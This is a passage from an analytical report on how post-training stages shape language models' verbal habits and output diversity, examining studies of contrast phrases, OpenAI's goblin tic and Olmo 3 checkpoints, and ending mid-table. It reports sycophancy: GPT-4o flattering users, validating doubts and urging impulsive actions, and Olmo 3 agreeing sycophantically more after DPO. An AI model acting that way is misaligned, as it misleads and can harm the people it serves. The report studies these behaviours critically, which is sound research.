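Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that neither DPO nor RLVR added the phrase. Peng and colleagues report that the Mandarin construction became more common after SFT in all five open model families they studied. They also report a further increase after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3).

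The English result is weaker than it looks. Before revision, the SFT version of Tülu used "rather than" 23 times in its 100 papers, and the DPO version used it 21 times. Counts this small make it hard to rule out either a halving or a two-thirds increase. The direction of the change also depends on the measure. In the 91 papers that the researchers kept for comparison, the average rate fell between SFT and DPO, but the number of papers containing the phrase rose from 14 to 18. At both stages, Tülu also wrote less than a quarter of the 6,400 words it was asked for, so the test provides little evidence about the long, detailed papers in which the newer commercial models use the phrase so often.

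Still, a strong effect should have been visible. The odds ratio for "rather than" in Tülu's own preference data was 1.09. If that preference had applied in full to research papers, the share of papers with the phrase would have risen from 15% to about 50%, according to the formula for the best possible policy with β at 0.05. It rose to 20%. Perhaps training optimised for the preference much less than the formula assumes, or the judges liked something else that tends to accompany the phrase, or a preference learned from chat answers didn't carry over to papers.

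The Mandarin rise is also small, at 0.154 per 10,000 characters. If the answers averaged 1,000 characters, that would be roughly 16 more uses in over 1,000 answers. Peng and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Their results also depend on choices about the data. For example, when they left out answers that hit the length limit, the rise in OLMo 2 between the base model and SFT became a fall.

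Peng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the preference data. Chosen answers contained the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% in Tülu 3 and 26.5% in OLMo 2. But in Tülu 3 it appeared in only 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones, out of 271,958 pairs. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time if raters were indifferent to the construction. OLMo 2's gap, 253 against 200, is harder to attribute to chance. After adjusting for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, however, the researchers found odds ratios of 0.95 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for OLMo 2, both compatible with no preference. The datasets also aren't independent, since nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts appear in OLMo 2's.

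So few examples are unlikely to have taught Tülu a habit. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted a bias towards lists in a reward model using 0.7% of the training pairs, but the formatted answer won in every one of those pairs. The Mandarin construction appears in at most 0.06% of Tülu's pairs, and it wins only slightly more often than it loses. Tülu also could not easily have picked up the habit from its English data, because the judge there disfavoured "not X but Y" (odds ratio 0.81).

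The rise at DPO may therefore be partly chance or a side effect. For example, DPO could have made the answers more emphatic in general, or led the models to answer in Chinese more often where they had previously used English. The second change would raise the number of Mandarin phrases per character without changing how the models write Chinese. In either case, the preference data would still be responsible in the broad sense used here, but not because of a preference for the construction itself.

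The two studies don't contradict each other as directly as their conclusions suggest, because they counted different constructions. In Tülu's English preference data, the odds ratios for "rather than" and "not X but Y" lie on opposite sides of 1. Zamaraeva and colleagues did not report how often the Tülu checkpoints used "not X but Y", the closest English match to the Mandarin form. Habits can also change differently within the same training run. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that later stages strengthened some behaviours Tülu 3 had learned at SFT and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

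Preference training can visibly change an open model's style. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO and found that its use of bold text rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 instances per response. Its use of "not X, but Y" contrasts did not change to a comparable degree.

### Why do commercial models have the habit?

In the tasks that Peng and colleagues could compare, people used the Mandarin construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters and the commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. The twelve open checkpoints ranged from 0 to 1.4, and ten were below 0.5. So even if DPO raised the rate, most of these open models still used the construction less than people did. In English, when Tülu worked from the titles and abstracts of the 2019 papers, it used "rather than" no more often than the papers did.

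Preference training alone is evidently not enough to create the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues infer that the habit comes from the commercial developers' preference data and training goals. That is possible, but the commercial models also differ from the open ones in almost every other way. The open checkpoints have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from older model families. The commercial developers also don't disclose their pre-training text, SFT examples or amount of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's low rate suggests that something changed after 2024, but we can't identify the change from the rate alone.

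Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, blames RLVR instead, because it reinforces the language a model used to reach the right answer to a math problem. Self-correction is useful in such work. *Artificial Epanorthosis* treats phrases like "Actually, let me reconsider" in models' reasoning as epanorthosis with a real function. This habit of correction could spread from reasoning into ordinary prose, but neither source tests whether it does. Tülu's RLVR stage produced no rise in "rather than", though one small model is weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind commercial models.

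Genre complicates all of these explanations. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counted a family of "not X, but Y" forms in text by three Claude models and in human writing of the same kinds. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, the models used them only 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested, and the human speeches are over a century old. But if raters had rewarded the construction everywhere, one would expect it most in answers to questions, because preference data consists largely of such answers. A reward that favours contrasts only in persuasive or formal writing would fit the counts better, though nobody has measured the reward separately by genre.

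### A cost that raters never see

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that if raters do like the construction, even though so many readers complain about it, the reason is how developers collect preferences. A disavowal can look like care or honesty in a single answer. Readers grow irritated as it recurs throughout a paper and then throughout a literature, but raters comparing two short answers don't see that repetition.

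Their data show how quickly a small cost can add up. Two of the researchers read uses of "rather than" without knowing which year they came from and marked the ones that annoyed them. The more easily annoyed of the two marked 11.5% of the uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019. If each use independently has a probability p of annoying a reader, the chance that a text with k uses contains at least one annoying use is

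1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each use has an 11.5% chance of being annoying (p = 0.115), a paper with eight uses, the 2026 average, has a 62% chance of containing at least one annoying use. The estimate for all 2026 papers is somewhat lower, at 51%, because the number of uses varies a lot between papers. For 2019 papers, it is about 1%. The two readers mostly disagreed about which uses were annoying, so a rater might well not mind a use that one of the readers found annoying.

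In a set that mixed human papers with ones by GPT models, the two readers marked 52% and 21% of the disavowals as annoying, compared with 9% and 5% of the other uses. Two AI coders found no disavowals among the uses from 2019 in that set. Disavowals became more common when models revised their papers in response to a critical review, when one would expect a model to try to look careful.

The conjecture combines two problems, repetition within one answer and repetition across many. If a phrase recurs ten times in one long paper, a rater who reads the whole paper can notice and penalise it. Raters of short chat answers have little chance to do this. In OLMo 2's preference data, the chosen answers that contained the Mandarin construction used it 1.2 times on average. Longer answers might solve this first problem. But if a phrase appears once in each of a thousand answers, a rater who judges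 one prompt at a time won't notice, however long the answers are. Raters who scored each answer on its own would miss it too, so the second problem isn't specific to pairwise comparison.

The conjecture explains why raters might fail to discourage the habit once a model has it. It doesn't explain the gap between open and commercial models, because the open models learned from pairwise comparisons too. It is also untested. To test it directly, researchers could ask raters to compare single answers with and without the construction, then whole batches of answers. If the conjecture is right, raters should prefer the construction more often when they compare single answers than when they compare batches.

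Zamaraeva and colleagues also predict that penalising one phrase would only push models towards another with the same function. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, its rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. But the researchers examined the Claude papers sentence by sentence and found little evidence of direct substitution. In revision, the three Claude models removed "rather than" from 158 sentences and replaced it with another contrast in only 29. Most of the new contrasts were in new sentences.

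Both studies examined models that others had already trained, so neither can show that changing the reward would have changed the habit. Peng and colleagues call for an experiment that keeps the SFT model, data sources, amount of training and prompts the same, edits only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeats the training with several random seeds.

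## Has a reward been traced to a verbal habit in a deployed model?

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the closest case so far. Outside researchers usually have only finished models and public datasets, but a developer can inspect its own rewards and the answers a model wrote during training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation, which found good evidence that one of the company's rewards favoured creature words. The company inferred, plausibly but without a controlled test, that this reward made the habit grow and spread.

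### From user complaints to one personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add both words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

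These percentages don't show how noticeable the habit was. Bogdanovici points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals. A rise from 4 to 11 mentions is a 175% increase whether the rate is per million responses or per thousand. A before-and-after comparison of live traffic also can't separate a change in the model from a change in what users ask about. At the time, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

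GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase and a second analysis. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality gave 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other traffic, its mentions per response were higher by a factor of

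(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The share of responses that mention goblins differs by the same factor only if those responses average the same number of mentions in both groups. A few long fantasy stories could contain a large part of either group's mentions.

OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion for the word would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration doesn't yet show that training is the cause. The system prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

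In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy users had then seen goblin mentions at the same rate as other users, the total would have fallen by about 66%. The drop is good evidence that the personality's system prompt caused many of the mentions, but it provides little evidence about the reward, because withdrawing a prompt doesn't retrain the model.

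### What the reward favoured

With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the investigators next compared answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

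That figure is the share of datasets with a positive difference. OpenAI doesn't report how large the differences were, which matters a great deal. Under the formula for the best possible policy with β at 0.05, a score advantage of 0.01 would multiply the odds of a goblin by 1.2, while an advantage of 0.1 would multiply them by 7.4.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, 16 of which would favour the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to favour either group, at least 16 out of 21 would favour the creature words about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be much less likely to arise by chance. But the investigators seem to have picked this reward after looking at several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely.

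Comparing answers to the same task gives better evidence than comparing unrelated answers, but weaker evidence than a minimal pair. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. In that case the reward could still have produced the habit, just as a reward for length can produce closing summaries, but removing the word alone would leave the model free to use another playful word. OpenAI searched later training data and also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

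OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the company built the reward or say whether people, an AI judge or a trained reward model gave the high scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but without confirmation from OpenAI, the case can't show that human raters prefer responses that mention goblins.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers without that prompt. To test whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

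Equal proportional increases can be very different in absolute terms. Suppose training raises the share of answers containing the word "goblin" from 1% to 4% under the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.04% elsewhere. Both shares quadruple, but most users outside the Nerdy personality would still never see the word. This pattern would make sense if training had raised the word's raw score by about the same amount in every context. At a temperature of 1, adding ln 4 (about 1.39) to the score quadruples the odds of drawing the word, whatever the prompt.

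The pattern is much less even in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky and 265% for Friendly, and fell for Efficient and Professional. Published readings of the chart disagree about the Default personality. PC Gamer reports a 64% rise, while *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) reports a 3.2% fall.

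Mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but less than 4 times as common under Friendly. This could be consistent with the training samples, because each released personality has its own system prompt, and a prompt for businesslike answers could suppress a word that training had made more likely. But OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results, and the deployed habit seems to have spread mainly to the more playful personalities.

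### From rollouts to training examples

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop spread the habit further. The reward made goblins more common in rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. The company used model-generated rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a model could learn the habit by imitation before it received any reward.

The KL penalty may not stop such a loop, because a reference model that learned from an earlier model's rollouts already has the habit. Suppose reinforcement learning quadruples the odds of a goblin, raising its share from 0.01% to about 0.04%. If the next model learns to imitate that output, it starts at about 0.04%, and the same reward raises the share to 0.16%. A third round raises it to 0.64%. In practice, rollouts are only part of the SFT data, so growth would be slower unless developers kept mainly high-scoring rollouts.

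A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports the proposed loop, but OpenAI gives no count and doesn't say how many were ordinary uses, such as answers to questions about fantasy games. It also doesn't report comparing models trained with and without these examples, so their effect on GPT-5.5 is unknown.

If the loop did operate, someone who examined only GPT-5.5's checkpoints might see goblins appear at SFT and conclude that rewards had nothing to do with them. But the goblins would have been in the SFT examples because of an earlier model's reward.

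### The missing comparison

The system prompt can explain why Nerdy answers mentioned goblins more than other answers did, but it can't by itself explain why those mentions rose as training continued. Something about the training must have raised them, and the Nerdy reward is the obvious candidate because it favoured the words and applied to those answers.

But the model was also learning from other rewards and tasks. A general reward for lively writing, for example, could have raised mentions both with and without the Nerdy prompt. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward, and it published no such run.

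The audit therefore shows the first of the three links in the causal claim, that the reward favoured answers with the feature, though it doesn't isolate the word from the surrounding style. For the second and third links, OpenAI observed that mentions grew during training and also outside the Nerdy prompt, and inferred that the Nerdy reward caused both increases.

GPT-5.5 adds some support for the theory that the habit had spread through training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers, so the Nerdy system prompt can't explain the increase. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. An undiscovered second source of goblins would also fit the evidence. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 trained on the Nerdy reward, on examples that the reward had influenced,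 or on both.

The reward could only amplify a word the model already used, so it doesn't explain why the model originally mentioned goblins rather than any of the many other things that could have served as a playful metaphor.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the model's developer, which chose which results to publish. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because the rewards and rollouts are private. OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake, and its account is unusually specific, but it also benefits from saying that it found and removed a fault.

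### The flattering GPT-4o

A year earlier, a change in rewards had probably altered ChatGPT's manner more broadly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day.

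The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift.

This could happen without any change in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.3 off the score of a flattering answer, while the feedback reward adds 0.4. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.23. If the two have equal weight, flattery raises it by 0.05. With β at 0.05, the first weighting would cut the odds of a flattering answer to about a hundredth of their starting value, while the second would multiply them by 2.7.

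OpenAI's return to the earlier model is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it reversed every part of the update at once, including changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these may have contributed. Lambert makes the more definite claim that the feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards. His explanation, which he labels an intuition, is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. OpenAI published no audit of the feedback reward's scores or measurement of how much flattery increased, so the evidence that a particular reward was responsible is weaker than in the goblin case.

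The failure also shows how a habit can pass a developer's tests. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This explanation resembles Zamaraeva and colleagues' conjecture about contrasts.

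Flattery differs in kind from the goblin habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a phrase count measures only wording. A model can praise every question in the same words and still correct every mistake, so to identify sycophancy, a researcher has to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

### Did the fix work?

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. This was sensible, since removing only the reward would have left the SFT examples in place. But because OpenAI made both changes together, we couldn't tell from a later decline in goblin mentions which change mattered.

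The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction prohibited talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could compare the two versions, but this would measure the effect of the instruction, not the reward.

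OpenAI's guide to the next generation, *Using GPT-6*, still warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It includes a prompt for developers that discourages "delve", "genuinely" and several stock phrases. The prompt doesn't mention creatures, which is a faint sign that goblins are no longer a common complaint. It also discourages using "X, not Y" to introduce an alternative the user never asked about, a habit that closely matches the unneeded corrections Peng and colleagues counted in Mandarin. The guide doesn't give rates for any of these habits or explain where they came from.

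OpenAI has announced other style changes in a similar way. TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* quotes a release note about reducing teasers such as "If you want…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI promised more direct answers and tighter formatting in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*.

Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight developers' models up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for example, gave goals and selected examples but no overall rate of verbal tics. Sycophancy gets more attention. Anthropic published average sycophancy scores of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The scores came from about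 4,000 automated investigations per model.

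## At which training stage do outputs become less varied?

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed text-davinci-002's stock answers to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained that model by another method. In one example, the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The older base model, davinci, chose fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt often changed which number text-davinci-002 favoured, but it usually still favoured one.

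Researchers at Conjecture, the company where the essay's author had worked, later tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and it did not settle on 97. The essay had used davinci as the baseline for text-davinci-002, but the researchers used code-davinci-002, the actual base model of text-davinci-002. On the handful of prompts they tried, code-davinci-002 was not consistently more random than text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were both built from it.

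Even with this correction, human preferences could still explain the reduced variety. OpenAI had said that models like text-davinci-002 learned from the same human feedback data as its published RLHF models, through a "similar but slightly different training method". According to the later researchers, the model was trained to imitate answers that raters had scored highly. That training could have taught it the raters' preferences without any reinforcement learning.

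Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked this out from the model's answers. Researchers need checkpoints from before and after each training stage, and a record of the data used in each stage, to find out when a model loses variety.

Two early studies compared training stages. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 outputs per prompt from summarisation models trained with and without RLHF. RLHF made answers to the same prompt less varied. It also made answers to different prompts more alike, which is closer to a stylistic attractor. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) examined creative tasks and traced the loss of variety to the reward stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras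 object that such studies attribute the loss to a training method without separating the method's effect from the effect of the data.

### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, ranging from maths and programming to news summaries and stories. The checkpoints belong to three training lines that start from the same base model.

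Models in the Think line learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data has about 2.3 million examples from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

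Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers deleted any written-out reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between the answers. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
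| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

DPO caused only a small drop in the Think line, but the model had just 38 points left when DPO began, so it lost about a tenth of what remained. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or more than a third.

The Instruct figure for SFT is misleading because Instruct-SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, not the base model. Variety fell from 100 in the base model to 38 after Think-SFT, rose to 62 after Instruct-SFT, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 at the end of training. The second round of SFT therefore increased variety, and DPO removed nearly all of that gain. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data, but acknowledge that it may also be an effect of retraining a model that had already collapsed. Nobody trained a model on the Instruct data directly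 from the base, so the two explanations can't be separated.

The averages also combine very different tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more variety than the two rounds of SFT combined on six of the 15 tasks, including news summaries, algebra and geometry. On stories, SFT removed 49 points and DPO removed 9. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, SFT removed 61 and DPO removed 2. Preference training therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the loss in the kinds of open-ended writing where people complain most about sameness.

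DPO is the only stage of Olmo 3's training that uses preference pairs. The reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty and mostly rewards answers that a program can check, although it also covers some general chat. The study therefore can't show what reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model would do.

Even the DPO pairs mostly don't record human preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that, for 125,000 pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Such pairs can still change how a model responds. Olmo 3 7B showed sycophantic agreement more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training the SFT checkpoint only on these pairs also produced more sycophantic agreement than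 training it only on pairs that GPT had judged. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so the difference must come from the preference data, though not necessarily from a judge favoring flattery.

The RL-Zero models may have kept much of their variety because training had changed them so little. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

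The RL-Zero models are the closest this study comes to changing only the reward, since they share a base model and a training method. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the model trained on maths kept 97% of the base model's variety, and the one trained on code kept 56%. But a later, longer run with code rewards kept 98%, so the 56% result doesn't establish that code rewards narrow a model's general writing. With one run per recipe, there's no way to tell how much of these gaps comes from the reward rather than chance or other changes to the training.

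### More words, fewer meanings

Wording often became more varied as meaning became less varied. For stories, the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while a length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different stories among the 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

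Some of the rise in wording variety probably reflects a weakness of the base model. At low temperatures, base models tend to repeat themselves within a text, which lowers their scores. At its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1.0, the base model scored 0.36 on the same measure, still far below the trained model's 0.80. The broad pattern is therefore the same, with the trained model using more varied language to tell more similar stories.

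Answers with similar embeddings can still express different opinions. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to check whether answers to the same prompt agreed with or contradicted one another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model had lost 78% of its embedding variety, but its answers contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did. Those contradictions could reflect a real range of views or just inconsistency.

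Embeddings are also poor at detecting stylistic habits, the main subject of this report. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to compare 90 pairs of chatbot answers, rating similarity of meaning and of form separately. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the meaning ratings but only 0.14 with the form ratings, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Whether both answers used lists correlated at 0.59 with the form ratings. If DPO taught a model to put every answer in bulleted lists, an embedding measure might barely detect the change.

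Qiu and colleagues separately measured how much models differed in form and in meaning at each stage of two training recipes. Distinctive conventions, the features of form that set one model apart from another, appeared at SFT. Preference training then strengthened some of these differences and weakened others, even as the meanings of the models' answers generally became more alike.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

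Some loss of variety is just an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a model answers a maths problem 16 times and gives eight correct solutions and eight different wrong ones. If training makes all 16 answers correct, their variety will probably fall because the wrong answers are gone.

To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers and separately among only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on six tasks with checkable answers. The last column divides the drop in variety among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

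| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
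| Longer programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Removing wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the apparent collapse on HumanEval but almost none of it on IFEval. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published averages and differ from those in the paper's text. The largest discrepancy is for MBPP, where the text attributes 38% of the drop to genuine narrowing. That looks like a mistake, since 38% is the share that removing wrong answers would explain.

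The split is also rougher than it seems, because the second measure includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model mostly does this on easy problems, so its average covers an easier set of prompts than the trained model's. If easy problems have fewer possible solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing.

More importantly, the method requires answers that can be marked right or wrong, so it can't be applied to stories. An AI judge preferred the Instruct model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was surely bad writing, though how much is unknown. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that models trained on preferences can have more variety than others if you count only high-quality outputs.

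A model may have acquired a stylistic habit if it always explains the right answer in the same format, but not if it has only stopped giving wrong answers. The evidence for narrowing in format is strongest on IFEval, but its prompts demand particular formats, so they are an unusual sample of what people ask for.

### Why do studies blame different stages?

OLMo 2 has a simpler training sequence than Olmo 3, with SFT followed by DPO and then RLVR. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, took ten answers per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter version. They fed the answers in turn to a separate base model and measured how hard the last one was to predict from the earlier ones, with a penalty for incoherent text. The more alike the answers are, the easier the last one is to predict.

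On 150 general requests, the score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for 76% of the total drop. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, SFT accounted for 63% of the drop and DPO for 32%.

The design may exaggerate the role of SFT. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the later checkpoints received it in their chat format, so the first comparison changes the format as well as the training. Answers were also limited to 100 tokens, which can make chat models look more uniform than they would in full answers, because they often begin in a conventional way.

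*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of the OLMo 2 models on story writing and found that the effect of each training stage varied with the training recipe and model size. A separate comparison of two preference methods started from an SFT model with a branching factor of 2.35. DPO lowered it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19. Over 100 tokens, the fall from 2.35 to 2.17 reduces the number of equally likely texts by a factor of about 2,900. The similarity between DPO and PPO suggests that the choice of algorithm may matter less than the decision to train on preferences at all.

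Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, make the strongest case against SFT. When they trained models themselves, variety fell as they added more SFT examples, and the models that fitted the SFT data most closely were the least varied. They explain this by treating an answer as the result of two choices, what to say and how to say it:

P(y|x) = Σ R(z|x) Q(y|x, z).

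Here z is the idea behind an answer, R is the model's distribution over ideas for prompt x, and Q is its distribution over ways of writing up a given idea. Developers want SFT to improve Q, so that the model answers clearly and helpfully. But ordinary SFT also pulls R towards the ideas in its examples. If most of the example stories are about lost kittens, the model learns to write about lost kittens as well as how to write a story for a user.

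To preserve the variety of ideas, Springer and colleagues attached short notes on subjects, genres and events to the pre-training documents. They also added notes to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples but excluded those notes from the loss, so SFT didn't directly train the model to copy the examples' choice of ideas. Given a prompt, the finished model writes notes first and then an answer that matches them. For stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. This is better evidence about a cause than a comparison of released checkpoints, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. We can't tell from it how much variety preference training would have removed afterwards.

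SFT doesn't always reduce variety. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models further on human answers, the models moved towards the human level of variety, whether they had started above or below it. SFT makes a model's outputs roughly as varied as its training examples, so examples from two teachers with similar habits will produce much less variety than examples from thousands of human writers.

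The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss is attributed to each. If SFT and DPO each halve the variety of a model's outputs, whichever runs first removes 50% of the base model's variety and the second removes 25%, although their proportional effects are equal. Measuring losses as percentages of the base model's variety therefore favours the conclusion that an early stage caused most of the loss.

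During SFT, a base model also learns to answer the question. Before that, it may wander off the subject, continue the prompt as a forum post or produce nonsense, all of which can count as variety. Comparing SFT with DPO is cleaner because both models already behave as assistants. This is one reason to take the 23 points lost at DPO in the Instruct line seriously, even though the drop at SFT was larger.

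A reward can still be the cause when outputs become less varied at SFT. The Instruct examples include answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If that training had made GPT-4's answers less varied, a model that imitated them would become less varied too. OpenAI has proposed that goblins spread by the same route.

### Can variety return without retraining?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the finished model generates its answers cannot by itself restore the lost variety. Their evidence comes mainly from a test on the Think models, which normally reason at length before they answer. That reasoning might lead every attempt to the same conclusion, so the researchers started each response with an empty reasoning section to make the model answer at once.

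This changed little on most tasks. For GSM8K, the embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, and for several programming tasks the distance fell. The paper reports that variety did not recover on any task, but its tables show large increases on all three summarisation tasks.

| Summaries of | Variety with reasoning | Variety without reasoning | Base model | Win rate with reasoning | Win rate without reasoning |
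|---|---|---|---|---|---|
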